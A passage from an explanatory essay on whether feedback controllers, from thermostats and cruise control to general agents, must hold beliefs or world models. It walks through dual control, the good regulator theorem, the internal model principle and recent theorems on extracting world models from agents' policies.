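This derivation is weaker evidence for the Bayesian view than the Kalman filter is. Baltieri himself calls active inference biased inference. If the room is at 17 degrees and the target is 20, the controller's estimate of the temperature lies between the two, even when the thermometer is good. Baioumy, in *Decision-Making in Robotics as Probabilistic Inference*, lists this bias among the method's limitations and reports that a version without it performed better on a simulated arm with two joints and a real one with seven. He grants that probabilistic inference can address any decision problem, but calls this "somewhat of a trivial statement" because one could say the same of mathematics. He thinks the question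 is whether treating a given problem this way is useful.

### When the agent has to experiment

The separation principle fails when the agent doesn't know what its actions do. Suppose that the thermometer is now perfect, the room is 4 degrees too warm, and an electrician may have connected the heating and cooling unit backwards. The equation becomes

next x = x + b·u + w

where b is +1 if the wiring is right and −1 if it is reversed, each with probability one half.

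An agent that follows the earlier recipe replaces b with its average, which is zero. Any effort then seems wasted, so the agent does nothing. An agent that looks one step ahead also does nothing, because the expected value of the next x² is 17 + u², which is lowest when u is zero. But when u is zero, the next reading is equally likely with either wiring, so the agent learns nothing about b and faces the same problem at the next step.

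Over ten steps, doing nothing gives an average total loss of 205. Suppose the agent instead starts by changing the temperature by 2 degrees in either direction, which is worth doing only because the result helps reveal the wiring. The room will end up near 2 or near 6, and with a disturbance of variance 1 the agent will identify the wiring correctly about 98 times in 100. If it does, and then controls the room normally, the total loss over the ten steps is about 81.

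In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named such problems dual control, because each action both steers the system and gathers information about it. Baltieri notes that these problems can't be separated into an estimator and a controller. The optimal agent has to store both the temperature and the probability that the wiring is right, and weigh the drawbacks of a larger push against the value of clearer evidence about the wiring. No fixed proportional gain can replace this agent, because the gain would have the wrong sign for one of the two wirings.

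A simple machine can still cope with unknown dynamics, as Ashby's homeostat did when its connections were reversed. In this room, a controller that changes the temperature by half the error, and reverses the sign of its correction whenever the room clearly moves the wrong way, would do nearly as well as the Bayesian agent. So the Bayesian agent is no longer equivalent to a fixed linear formula when the dynamics are unknown, but this doesn't show that feedback is inadequate.

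### Acting on a sampled hypothesis

Exact dual control usually requires far too much computation to be practical. Ortega's (2010) Cambridge doctoral thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, starts from this difficulty. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that adapts optimally to any computable environment, had impressed Ortega, but it is uncomputable, and scaled-down versions had handled only toy problems. Spiders and ants, by contrast, do well with few resources. Ortega also objected that the classical theory requires an agent to choose its whole policy before it starts.

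His alternative, the Bayesian control rule, treats the right policy as one more unknown. For each hypothesis θ about the environment, the designer supplies a policy suited to it. The agent then chooses an action a with this probability:

P(a | past) = Σ P(θ | past) × P(a | θ, past)

In effect, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In the room with the doubtful wiring, it sets u to −2 or +2 with equal probability, and either action will probably reveal the wiring. The agent therefore avoids getting stuck at zero without calculating what information is worth.

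The agent should not treat its own choice of action as evidence about the wiring. Only the policy for correct wiring sets u to −2, so an agent that did this would become certain that the wiring was correct before the temperature had moved. Ortega avoids this by treating actions as interventions, which set a variable from outside. The agent then updates its probabilities only on how the room responds.

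The rule gives up optimality to save computation. An agent using it explores because it is uncertain, whether or not what it learns will be useful enough to justify exploring. Ortega proves that the rule converges on the right policy only under restrictive conditions. The rule still needs a prior over the hypotheses and a policy for each one.

### Control without a prior

An engineer may have no basis for a prior at all. Carruth, Eggl and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Agnostic Control of Unknown Linear Dynamics*, mention a pilot trying to land an aeroplane that has suddenly lost a wing, who can't wait for good long-run performance. They study a much simpler system, a particle on a line whose position q changes as follows:

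dq = (a·q + u)dt + noise

The controller's task is to keep q near zero with little effort, but the value of a is unknown. If a is large and positive, the particle moves quickly away from zero unless the controller pushes back hard.

If the controller does have a prior for a, everything relevant in the particle's history reduces to two running totals. One adds up the squared position, and the other adds up the position multiplied by the movement that the controls didn't cause. The first total also measures how much the controller has been able to learn about a. It grows only while the particle is away from zero, so a controller that held the particle exactly at zero would never learn a.

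Without a prior, the expected cost is undefined, so the mathematicians minimise worst-case regret instead. For each value of a, the regret is the extra cost compared with an opponent who knew a from the start, measured as a difference or a ratio. The worst-case regret is the largest regret for any a in the allowed range.

Carruth and colleagues prove that when a is known only to lie in a bounded range, the best strategy is the optimal Bayesian strategy for a particular prior. This prior gives all its probability to a finite set of values of a, exactly those at which the strategy's regret is greatest. They conclude that the controller should "pretend to believe" this prior.

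The last step of the proof shows that no strategy has a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian one. If one did, its regret would be lower at every value in the finite set, since the Bayesian strategy's regret is at its maximum at each of them. Its expected cost under the prior would then also be lower, which is impossible because the Bayesian strategy minimizes that cost. Proving that a suitable prior exists is harder. That part relies on an assumption about the solutions of a differential equation, which the mathematicians have checked by simulation but not proved.

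*Controlling Unknown Linear Dynamics with Almost Optimal Regret* (Carruth, Eggl and colleagues, 2023) covers the case where *a* may be any number. It gives a strategy whose worst-case regret is within any chosen percentage of the minimum, again by reducing the problem to a Bayesian one with finitely many possible values of *a*.

These results strengthen the claim that an effective machine must behave like a Bayesian agent. The designer specified no prior and asked only for protection against the worst case, yet the best strategy is Bayesian. But the systems are very simple, with one dimension and one unknown number, and the prior is an odd kind of belief. In an earlier toy problem, *Optimal control with learning on the fly* (2020) found that the best strategy uses a bell-curve prior whose width depends on how the designer measures regret. When regret is a difference in cost, the width has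 to go to infinity, and the best strategy is a limit of Bayesian strategies that doesn't correspond to any actual prior. Evidence about a doesn't depend on whether the designer measures regret as a difference or a ratio, so such a prior is better understood as a tool for calculation than as an opinion about a.

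## Whether successful regulation requires a model

Whether the one-line room controller held a belief depended partly on what counts as a belief, and the same problem arises with models. Kennaway's readers agreed with him about how a thermostat works but disagreed about whether it contains a model of the room, because they used the word "model" in different senses.

For Kennaway, a controller contains a model if it has internal signals that relate to each other as the corresponding things outside do. He accepted a reader's example, the Smith predictor, which controls processes that respond with a delay. An identifiable part of it runs a simulation of the process. A thermostat has no such part. Kennaway allowed that one could call the bend of its metal strip a trivial model of the temperature, with one variable and no other structure. But a thermometer may have the same strip without controlling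 anything. The thermostat works because it turns the heater on below one temperature and off above another, and this rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

Silas Barta, one of the readers, proposed a much weaker test. A controller has a model of its environment if there is mutual information between them, which means that knowing the state of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the heater runs for 45 minutes of every hour on cold nights and 15 minutes on mild ones, and both kinds of night are equally common. Someone who finds the switch on can raise the probability of a cold night from 0.5 to 0.75. Checking the switch gives about 0.19 bits of information on average, so on Barta's definition the thermostat has a model of weather that it doesn't sense.

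Barta's definition of a model is precise and easy to measure, but it applies to almost anything affected by its surroundings, including a puddle in the rain. Kennaway's definition excludes the puddle. One version requires that somebody designed the signals to correspond to the world, which would rule out any model that a network acquired in training. Another version requires only the correspondence, and is more useful here.

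### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby recognized that "model" is hard to define. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They also conceded that one might seem able to prove almost any claim, including their title, by adjusting the definitions. In their theorem, a regulator is a model of a system if a fixed rule assigns one of the regulator's actions to each state of the system.

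They also needed a definition of success, and chose the lowest possible entropy of the outcome. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if there are two equally likely outcomes.

The proof is easy to follow on a small example. A regulator observes the day's weather and chooses one of four responses, which together with the weather determine what the room is like:

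| Weather | Heater on high | Heater on low | Everything off | Fan on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | too hot | comfortable | too cold | too cold |
| Mild | too hot | too hot | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | too hot | comfortable |

The three kinds of weather are equally likely. One regulator leaves everything off on mild days and uses the fan on hot ones, but on cold days it turns on the low heater only half the time, at random. The room is comfortable five days out of six and too cold on the sixth, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. The entropy would fall to 0.41 bits if the regulator used the low heater on three cold days out of four, and to zero if it did so on every cold day.

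The same step works in general. If a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it can shift probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall. Making two probabilities more unequal always lowers entropy, so the original regulator did not achieve the lowest possible outcome entropy. A regulator that does achieve it must therefore produce a single outcome in each state.

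The regulator may still act at random on mild days, when either running the fan or switching everything off makes the room comfortable. Conant and Ashby call such randomness unnecessary complexity. Without it, the regulator has exactly one response to each kind of weather, which is the fixed rule they set out to find.

This result is much weaker than the title implies, because not every good regulator fits the definition of a model. For example, a regulator that tosses a coin on mild days is just as successful but doesn't fit it. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, adds that a regulator without randomness isn't always simpler to build, since removing noise can take extra work.

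The definition of success is also odd. A regulator that leaves the heater on high all year makes the room too hot every day, so the outcome has zero entropy. Because the regulator always does the same thing, its response to each kind of weather is also fixed. Under the theorem, it therefore qualifies as one of the best regulators and as a model of the weather, even though the room is unbearable and nobody could learn anything about the weather from the heater.

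A regulator can achieve good outcomes without modeling the system. Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole at any putter angle between 60 and 120 degrees. The simplest regulator keeps the putter at one arbitrary angle in that range, such as 63 degrees, and the ball always goes in. Because the angle is constant, it is trivially a function of the hole's position, but it doesn't model that position.

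Another limitation is that the regulator in the proof observes the weather directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. An ordinary thermostat responds to the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby illustrated this difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain generates more heat only after the blood gets colder. The cow's skin also senses cold air directly, so when somebody blows ice-cold air past the animal, its brain temperature rises without falling first. They considered regulation by error primitive and inferior because some variation must always remain, but they thought the theorem applied to it too.

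Kennaway later objected that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats, because the disturbance doesn't directly affect the controller. At the least, the theorem's conclusion doesn't hold for them. A thermostat turns the heater on and off many times while the weather stays equally cold, so no fixed rule determines its action from the weather. It also lets the temperature vary by a degree, so it isn't optimal in Conant and Ashby's sense and doesn't contradict their theorem. But people are content with that much variation, and the theorem, which is about optimal regulators, doesn't establish what a regulator needs to do that well.

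### Observing before the goal is known

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thought the paper's title very misleading and looked for conditions under which a regulator would have to contain a model. In his version, the regulator receives information in two stages. It first observes something about the state of the system and stores some of that information in a memory. It then learns which "game" it is playing, meaning how its actions and the state of the system will determine the outcome and the outcome's value. Finally, it has to choose an action using the contents of the memory and the rules of the game.

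The heater and the open window show why the order matters. With the utilities used earlier, heating is the better action whenever the probability of an open window is above one half. A controller that has these utilities in advance can store a single bit, for "heat" or "don't heat", and discard its readings. If the energy company then announces a surcharge of c points on heating, the threshold rises from one half to (8 + c)/16, but the controller no longer has the readings.

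The readings give a probability of 0.60 on one morning and 0.65 on another. Without a surcharge, the controller should heat on both. With a surcharge of 2, the threshold is 0.625, so it should heat only on the second. If it has stored one bit, it can't distinguish the two mornings. If the surcharge may take any value between −8 and 8, where a negative value is a subsidy, a threshold can fall between any two different probabilities, so the controller has to remember the exact probability to be sure of choosing the best action.

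It doesn't need to remember anything else, because if two mornings have the same probability, the same action is best at every surcharge, even if the readings were different. The smallest memory that always allows the best action therefore corresponds one to one with the posterior distribution. Wentworth proves this for systems with more than two states, provided that any two different posteriors have different best actions in at least one game. The memory may encode the posterior in any form, much as the growl counter encodes a probability as a lead.

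Unlike Conant and Ashby's result, this one gives a reason for a machine to hold something that deserves to be called a belief. But its conditions are demanding. A machine with plenty of memory can keep every reading and wait until the game begins to work out what to do. One that can tolerate a few mistakes can round the probability. The result doesn't apply to a thermostat, because somebody has already set its goal and it acts on each reading immediately.

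### The internal model principle

Conant and Ashby's idea also had a successor in control theory, the internal model principle that Francis and Wonham published in 1976. It applies to controllers that eliminate the error completely while a disturbance continues. A feedback controller receives no signal when the error is zero, so something inside it must keep generating the signal that cancels the disturbance.

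In the cruise control, the integral term settled at 10 per cent of throttle on the hill, and it would settle at 20 per cent on a hill twice as steep. Under the internal model principle, the integrator is a model of a constant disturbance because it keeps its value when there is no error, just as the hill keeps its gradient, and has a different value for each gradient.

If the same car drives over rolling hills, the acceleration due to the road might swing smoothly between −1 and +1 mph per second and back every 20 seconds. The integral is no longer enough, and the speed swings by about 1.9 mph either side of 50 for as long as the hills last. To remove this error, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of 20 seconds, which will keep moving the throttle up and down after the error has gone. If the hills then start coming every 21 seconds, some of the error returns, and with one reasonable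 choice of gain the speed swings by about 0.3 mph either side of 50. According to Sepulchre, this need for an exact internal generator makes the calibration requirements unrealistic.

The oscillator also satisfies Kennaway's definition. It needs two internal variables, each driving the other, just as the gradient and its rate of change are related on regular hills. The integral is a borderline case because it is one number and the only relation it copies is staying the same.

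Wonham later stated the principle without differential equations. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation of this version, describes three main conditions:

- The controller and its environment together reach a set of good states and never leave it.
- The sequence of controller states would be enough to work out where in that set the whole system started.
- Within the good states, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.

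Each state in which the system can remain therefore has its own controller state, and the controller's states change in step with those of the whole system. An observer who knew the correspondence could track the hills by looking only at the controller.

Many successful controllers don't meet these conditions. The thermostat fails the last one, because its switch stays on or turns off depending on whether the reading has reached 21 degrees. The cruise control with only a proportional term never eliminates its error on a hill. A controller that measures the disturbance separately still receives information when the error is zero, so it doesn't need to generate the disturbance internally. The principle explains why integral control works well, but it doesn't show that all regulation requires a model.

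Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, asked whether these models are related to the Bayesian models of cognitive science. They define a model as a simplified version of a system that meets one condition. Letting the original system take a step and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and then letting the model take a step. They prove that wherever the internal model principle gives such a model, an observer can also interpret the controller as a Bayesian filter, which updates its beliefs about a hidden state as observations arrive. However, these beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities.

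Baltieri and colleagues point out that this filter is very simple because it makes no real use of its inputs. Once the cruise control's integral matches the hill, the speedometer reads 50 whatever the gradient is, so the reading can't change the controller's "belief" about the hill. With an oscillator, the attributed belief changes as the car crosses the hills, but it would change in the same way without the reading. The learning happened earlier, while the speed was still wrong and the integral was still changing. The principle describes the controller after it has finished learning, so it leaves out the part of the process that most resembles Bayesian inference.

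### A theorem for every regulator

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) does without most of these assumptions. Its theorem covers the thermostat, and the following example of a simple room shows how.

Every minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat then reads the temperature. It switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above, and otherwise leaves the switch alone. An observer decides that temperatures from 19 to 21 are acceptable, so the good set consists of every combination of switch position and temperature in that range.

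Some of these combinations don't last. If the heater is off at 19 degrees, the room will be at 18 a minute later. A regulating set is a non-empty collection of good combinations that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. Here the regulating set is a cycle of four:

| Heater | Temperature | One minute later |
|---|---|---|
| On | 19 | On at 20 |
| On | 20 | Off at 21 |
| Off | 21 | Off at 20 |
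| Off | 20 | On at 19 |

The belief map assigns to each switch position all the temperatures that occur with it in the regulating set. The observer interprets the thermostat as believing that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 degrees when it is off.

These beliefs change as evidence comes in. If the room is at 19 or 20 and the heater is on, the room will be at 20 or 21 a minute later. If the reading is then 21, the thermostat switches the heater off, and its new belief, "20 or 21", is true. If the reading is 20, the heater stays on, and the new belief, "19 or 20", is also true. Both beliefs are vaguer than the reading, which gave the exact temperature. Virgo and colleagues allow this kind of forgetting, as long as the belief never excludes a state that is still possible given the earlier belief, the action and the reading.

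If a combination of controller and environment states belongs to the regulating set, the next one does too, so the belief attached to the controller's new state must include the environment's new state. Because every combination in the set is good, everything the controller "believes" possible satisfies the goal. Conversely, beliefs that update consistently and always satisfy the goal define a regulating set. This proves that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having such beliefs.

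The theorem applies whatever the controller is supposed to regulate. It also applies to an animal that keeps its own body temperature steady, and the beliefs that the observer attributes to the animal are about its surroundings.

However, the beliefs in the proof are just the regulating set sorted by the controller's state, not a new part of the controller. The observer chooses what counts as the controller, what counts as good and which regulating set to use, and other choices may give other beliefs. Virgo and colleagues say that these beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, but that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real. The result therefore supports interpreting the controller as if it had beliefs, but doesn't show that it represents them explicitly.

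The interpretation also has few features of a Bayesian agent, since each belief is a list of possibilities without probabilities and the goal only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable. The proof applies to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, and Virgo and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to extend the proof to random systems.

One test case is a doorstop. It has only one state, so the observer attributes a single belief to it, that the door and everything around it are somewhere in the regulating set. This belief never changes, and it is true as long as the doorstop works. A detective is at the other extreme, looking for clues, talking to witnesses and ruling out suspects. Under the theorem, the observer should attribute beliefs that follow what the detective finds out, because success depends on many exchanges between the detective's knowledge and the world.

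Virgo and colleagues therefore reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that a designer should always begin by building a model. Every good regulator has a model in the new sense, but it may be as trivial as the doorstop's. This definition accounts for the apparent counterexamples, but it also means that saying a system "has a model" adds little to saying that it regulates.

### The triviality objection

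Scientists have cited the older principles to support much stronger conclusions. Thobani gives examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics, including a paper that used the good regulator theorem as proof that the brain needs models that let it imagine possible futures. He objects that these principles define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems without any real model. If so, the theorems are no evidence that intelligent behaviour needs models, though models may still be necessary for some other reason.

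His first counterexample to the internal model principle is a bicycle with a suspension spring. He treats the spring as the controller and the ground under the front wheel as the source of disturbances. Each height of the ground gives the spring a different length, and in his example the ground gradually levels out. The spring's length therefore tracks the terrain, as the principle's definition requires. But the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, and nobody could use the spring alone to predict the terrain ahead.

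A defender could require that the controller keep matching the system without the system acting on it. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach; if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. The rock also contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation. The rock's location shows what the first wave was and the clock shows how many have come since, which together determine the present wave. With suitable groupings of its states, the rock satisfies the definition of an internal model, even though the waves no longer affect it. Yet the rock doesn't do anything with this information, and a person couldn't easily use it either, because the grouping may need an endless list of clock states.

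In three of the examples, the regulator makes no difference to whether things go well: the golf ball goes in at any angle, the ground levels out by itself, and the rock doesn't influence the waves. A defender of the principles could reasonably exclude these by requiring that the regulator make a difference. But the doorstop would meet that requirement, because the door would swing shut without it. It shows that a regulator can be indispensable and still have no model in any interesting sense, so Thobani's conclusion holds even if the other three examples are excluded.

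### What would make a model more than trivial

Thobani suggests that a real model must make predictions about something in the world, and that an agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its actions. Many people also expect a model to run without input from the thing it represents. Thobani thinks that requiring complete independence is too strict, but that some independence may be needed.

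An engineer could test for this by freezing a controller's sensor while everything is going well. The thermostat in the simple room would leave the heater on or off indefinitely, and the temperature would be out of range within three minutes. The cruise control with an integral term would keep supplying 10 per cent throttle, in effect predicting that the road will continue as it is, so the car would stay at 50 mph until the gradient changed. A controller with the right oscillator would in effect predict the changing road and keep the speed steady over one hill after another.

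The doorstop would also keep working, since it has no sensor to freeze. But its state is the same whether the door is heavy or light and the day windy or calm. A non-trivial model has to differ when the relevant facts differ, as the integral does on hills of different gradients.

The stored information also has to affect what the machine does. If someone changed the integral from 10 to 20 per cent, the car would apply the throttle needed for a hill twice as steep and speed up until feedback corrected it. Resetting the rock's clock would not change what the rock does.

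Another test is whether the information is still useful when the goal changes. If the driver raises the set speed from 50 to 60 on the same hill, the integral changes while the car accelerates. In the simple equations used here, it then returns to 10 per cent, because its final value depends on the hill and not on the set speed. The one-line room controller would fail this test, because its formula mixed what the agent believed with what it wanted.

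On these tests, keeping a room at about 20 degrees requires no model. A feedback controller needs one to eliminate error completely when a disturbance it can't sense directly keeps changing. A machine may also need one if it has little memory and must collect information before it knows its goal. This is often true of machines that people use for many different tasks, but never of a thermostat.

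## Whether competence at many goals requires a world model

A thermostat does one kind of job, whatever temperature its owner chooses. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that a machine able to pursue many different goals must contain a model of its environment. They proved that if such a machine succeeds often enough, one can work out from its policy alone how its environment responds to its actions. They contrast this result with Brooks's view that the world is its own best model.

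They also mean more by "model" than Conant and Ashby did. For them, a world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, with a known limit on the error. An engineer could use it to simulate the environment.

### The environment, the goals and the agent

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The transition function gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, the agent always knows which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions.

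Suppose a delivery robot works in a building where one door sticks. When the robot pushes, the door opens with probability 0.7 and the robot goes through. Otherwise the robot stays where it is. The door swings shut after the robot goes through, and the robot can go back and try again.

A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of them. "Collect the parcel, then push the door, then be in the next room at the following step" has a depth of three. A goal can also offer alternatives. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. To do this well, the robot has to choose the alternative more likely to work.

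The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one for the same goal and history. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would complete a delivery 80 per cent of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must complete it at least 60 per cent of the time. This definition requires only competence, not the coherent preferences that Savage's theorem assumes.

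### Finding where the choice flips

Suppose an engineer wants to find the door's probability of opening by looking only at the robot's choices. She tells it to push the door ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. If its first move is to turn left, the door must open at most k times. If its first move is to turn right, the door must open more than k times. The chances of success are:

| k | Turn left (at most k openings) | Turn right (more than k openings) |
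|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

A perfect robot turns right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. It switches at the median number of openings, so the engineer divides 7 by 10 and gets 0.7. Her estimate is this accurate partly by luck, because any probability between about 0.64 and 0.74 would make the robot switch at the same place, but more pushes would narrow this range. She can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

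Feedback can't help the robot here. A robot that knew nothing about the door could push it and count how often it opened, but only after it had committed itself by turning left or right.

An imperfect robot may flip in the wrong place. With δ = 0.4, it can still turn right at k = 7, because 0.38 is more than 60 per cent of 0.62. It would then flip at k = 8, and the engineer would estimate 0.8. But it can't turn right at k = 8, because 0.15 is far below 60 per cent of 0.85.

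### How accurate the extracted model is

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the goal depth, not the number of pushes. Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because the first move counts as one sub-goal and each push adds two, the push itself and its outcome. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible error is:

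| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success therefore still reveals an accurate model if its goals are deep enough. For a perfect agent, the bound overstates the error. The flip gives the exact median number of openings, which is never more than one away from the average, so fifty pushes (a depth of 101) leave an error of at most 0.02.

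The bound is much less informative about rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error at a depth of 101 can be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent at all goals of that depth and still not distinguish a rare event from an impossible one.

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small set of them. These goals are strange. For example, few people would ask a robot to push a door 50 times and succeed at most 35 times. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of goals would also be sufficient. This matters because a robot trained on ordinary deliveries might be good at those but bad at the goals in the proof.

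### Immediate goals and the thermostat

A companion theorem covers agents that are competent only at goals they must achieve at the next step. Even if an agent is perfect at all such goals, its policy does not bound any of the environment's transition probabilities.

Suppose two doors lead to the next room and the robot always chooses the left one. An observer can conclude that the left door is at least as likely to open as the right, but both might open 99 times in 100 or only 1 time in 100. The proof uses the case where every action has the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any choices are compatible with any probability.

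A thermostat is close to being an agent that is perfect at immediate goals, but it is less general. In a room where the heater adds or removes a degree each minute, turning the dial up or down makes the thermostat respond correctly to goals such as "be warmer in a minute". A perfect agent would also have to handle "be at either 17 or 23 degrees in a minute", which nobody can set on a dial.

A thermostat can keep a room comfortable for thirty years by repeating the same immediate response. It never has to choose between two plans according to how they will turn out many steps later, so the theorem about deeper goals gives no reason to think it contains a model, and no reason to reject Kennaway's description of it.

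### Extracting models from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The researchers used a simpler version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The average errors in the extracted probabilities included:

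| Goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Going beyond a depth of 50 made little difference, probably because the agents' own knowledge was limited. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action an average of 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

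These agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth, they failed completely at some goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the bound useless. The extraction still worked because their average failure rate was low.

However, the agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with that estimate, although the extraction procedure used only the resulting policy. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces one.

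*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem that requires only a low average failure rate and allows the agent to choose at random. It treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the better side wins 90 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 5 per cent can choose the worse side at most about 6 per cent of the time. If the better side wins only 55 per cent of the time, the same agent can choose the worse side about 28 per cent of the time, so the agent's choices reveal less when the odds are close. However deep the goals are, an average failure rate of 2 per cent still leaves room for an average error of about 0.02.

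### Agents that cope with a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt had proved a related theorem about agents that keep a single goal while their environment changes.

A heating controller with no thermometer could use a camera to count the jumpers in an office. People put on jumpers when they are cold, so the controller does well by heating when it sees a lot of them. But if the company introduces a uniform that includes a jumper, the controller will overheat the office. A more robust controller would ignore jumpers when told about the uniform but still respond to them when told that somebody had broken a window. An engineer could infer from these responses that cold makes people wear jumpers and not the other way round.

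The theorem generalises this. An agent whose losses stay below a fixed bound over a large set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and for an optimal agent the model is exact. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the intuition that, to keep control of an outcome despite outside interference, an agent has to know what directly affects that outcome, what affects those causes, and so on.

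The theorem requires the changes to affect all these causes. If only dress codes change, a controller could learn about clothing and nothing else.

Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In an office that never changes, an agent with many goals needs to know that an hour of heating usually leads to a warm room where few people wear jumpers. It doesn't need to know whether the warmth causes people to take off their jumpers or taking them off causes the warmth, because the transition function is the same either way. Nayebi adds that even a perfect transition function gives only the probable results of each action. It doesn't determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

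### When the agent cannot see everything

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that always know the current state. Richens and colleagues left open what other agents would have to learn, and several researchers have since worked on that question.

In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proved that the extraction still works for an agent that sees nothing. A blind robot can wander at random until it happens to have pushed the sticking door ten times. Because it has unlimited time, its chance of success depends only on the 0.7 probability and on whether it turned left or right at the start. To choose the better turn, it has to know which outcome is more likely.

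Cifuentes admits that this is strange. The goals refer to the true state of the world, so the blind robot can achieve one without knowing it. If the goals referred to what the robot observes, a blind robot could be optimal without knowing anything about the building. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

The same paper allows the agent to choose at random, but only if δ is below one half. A robot that chooses between left and right by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices reveal nothing.

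Cifuentes can also use much simpler goals. The original goal of pushing the door ten times covers 1,024 sequences of openings and failures, divided between the two alternatives. Cifuentes needs goals with only two sequences, such as "the door opens ten times in a row, or it sticks three times in a row". If the door opens with probability 0.7, the chance of ten openings in a row is 0.028, compared with 0.027 for three failures and 0.09 for two. A perfect robot would therefore choose ten openings over three failures, but two failures over ten openings. Those choices would put the probability between about 0.70 and 0.75. This makes the theorem harder to dismiss as a result about agents with impossibly broad abilities.

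Nayebi avoids the problem of the blind robot by testing agents on what they will observe. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a particular observation. Simple yes-or-no bets show only whether it should consider the observation more likely than not. If the agent can instead choose between that bet and a lottery with known odds, the odds at which it switches give the probability. The lottery resembles the spinner used to measure a probability in Savage's theory.

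Nayebi's result on memory comes closest to what the Bayesian side wants to show. Take two histories from the tiger problem, "left, left" and "right, right, right, left". Both end with a growl from the left, but the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97 after the first and on the right with probability 0.97 after the second. If the two histories are equally common, a machine that remembers only the last growl can guess the correct side only half the time, whereas one that remembers which side has had more growls, and by how many, is right 97 per cent of the time. Nayebi proves more generally that a machine with a low failure rate must have a memory that distinguishes histories requiring opposite confident bets.

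Kaelbling and colleagues had shown that a belief state is all the memory an agent needs. Nayebi's theorem shows that an agent needs at least the part of a belief state that its tasks test. The growl counter already distinguishes these two histories, so even this result doesn't require an explicit belief.

Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* extends the 2025 result to agents that an experimenter can return to an earlier situation and question again. The resets don't have to be exact. The method recovers how the agent's observations will develop but not the hidden states behind them.

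### Knowledge in pieces

Real agents are often good at some things and poor at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically close to optimal only at critical transitions, such as bottlenecks that many plans have to pass through. Where an agent isn't competent, we can construct a false model under which its policy would do just as well, so we can't tell from the policy which model is true. For example, we might learn a lot about the sticking door from the delivery robot's choices, but nothing about a lift it never uses properly.

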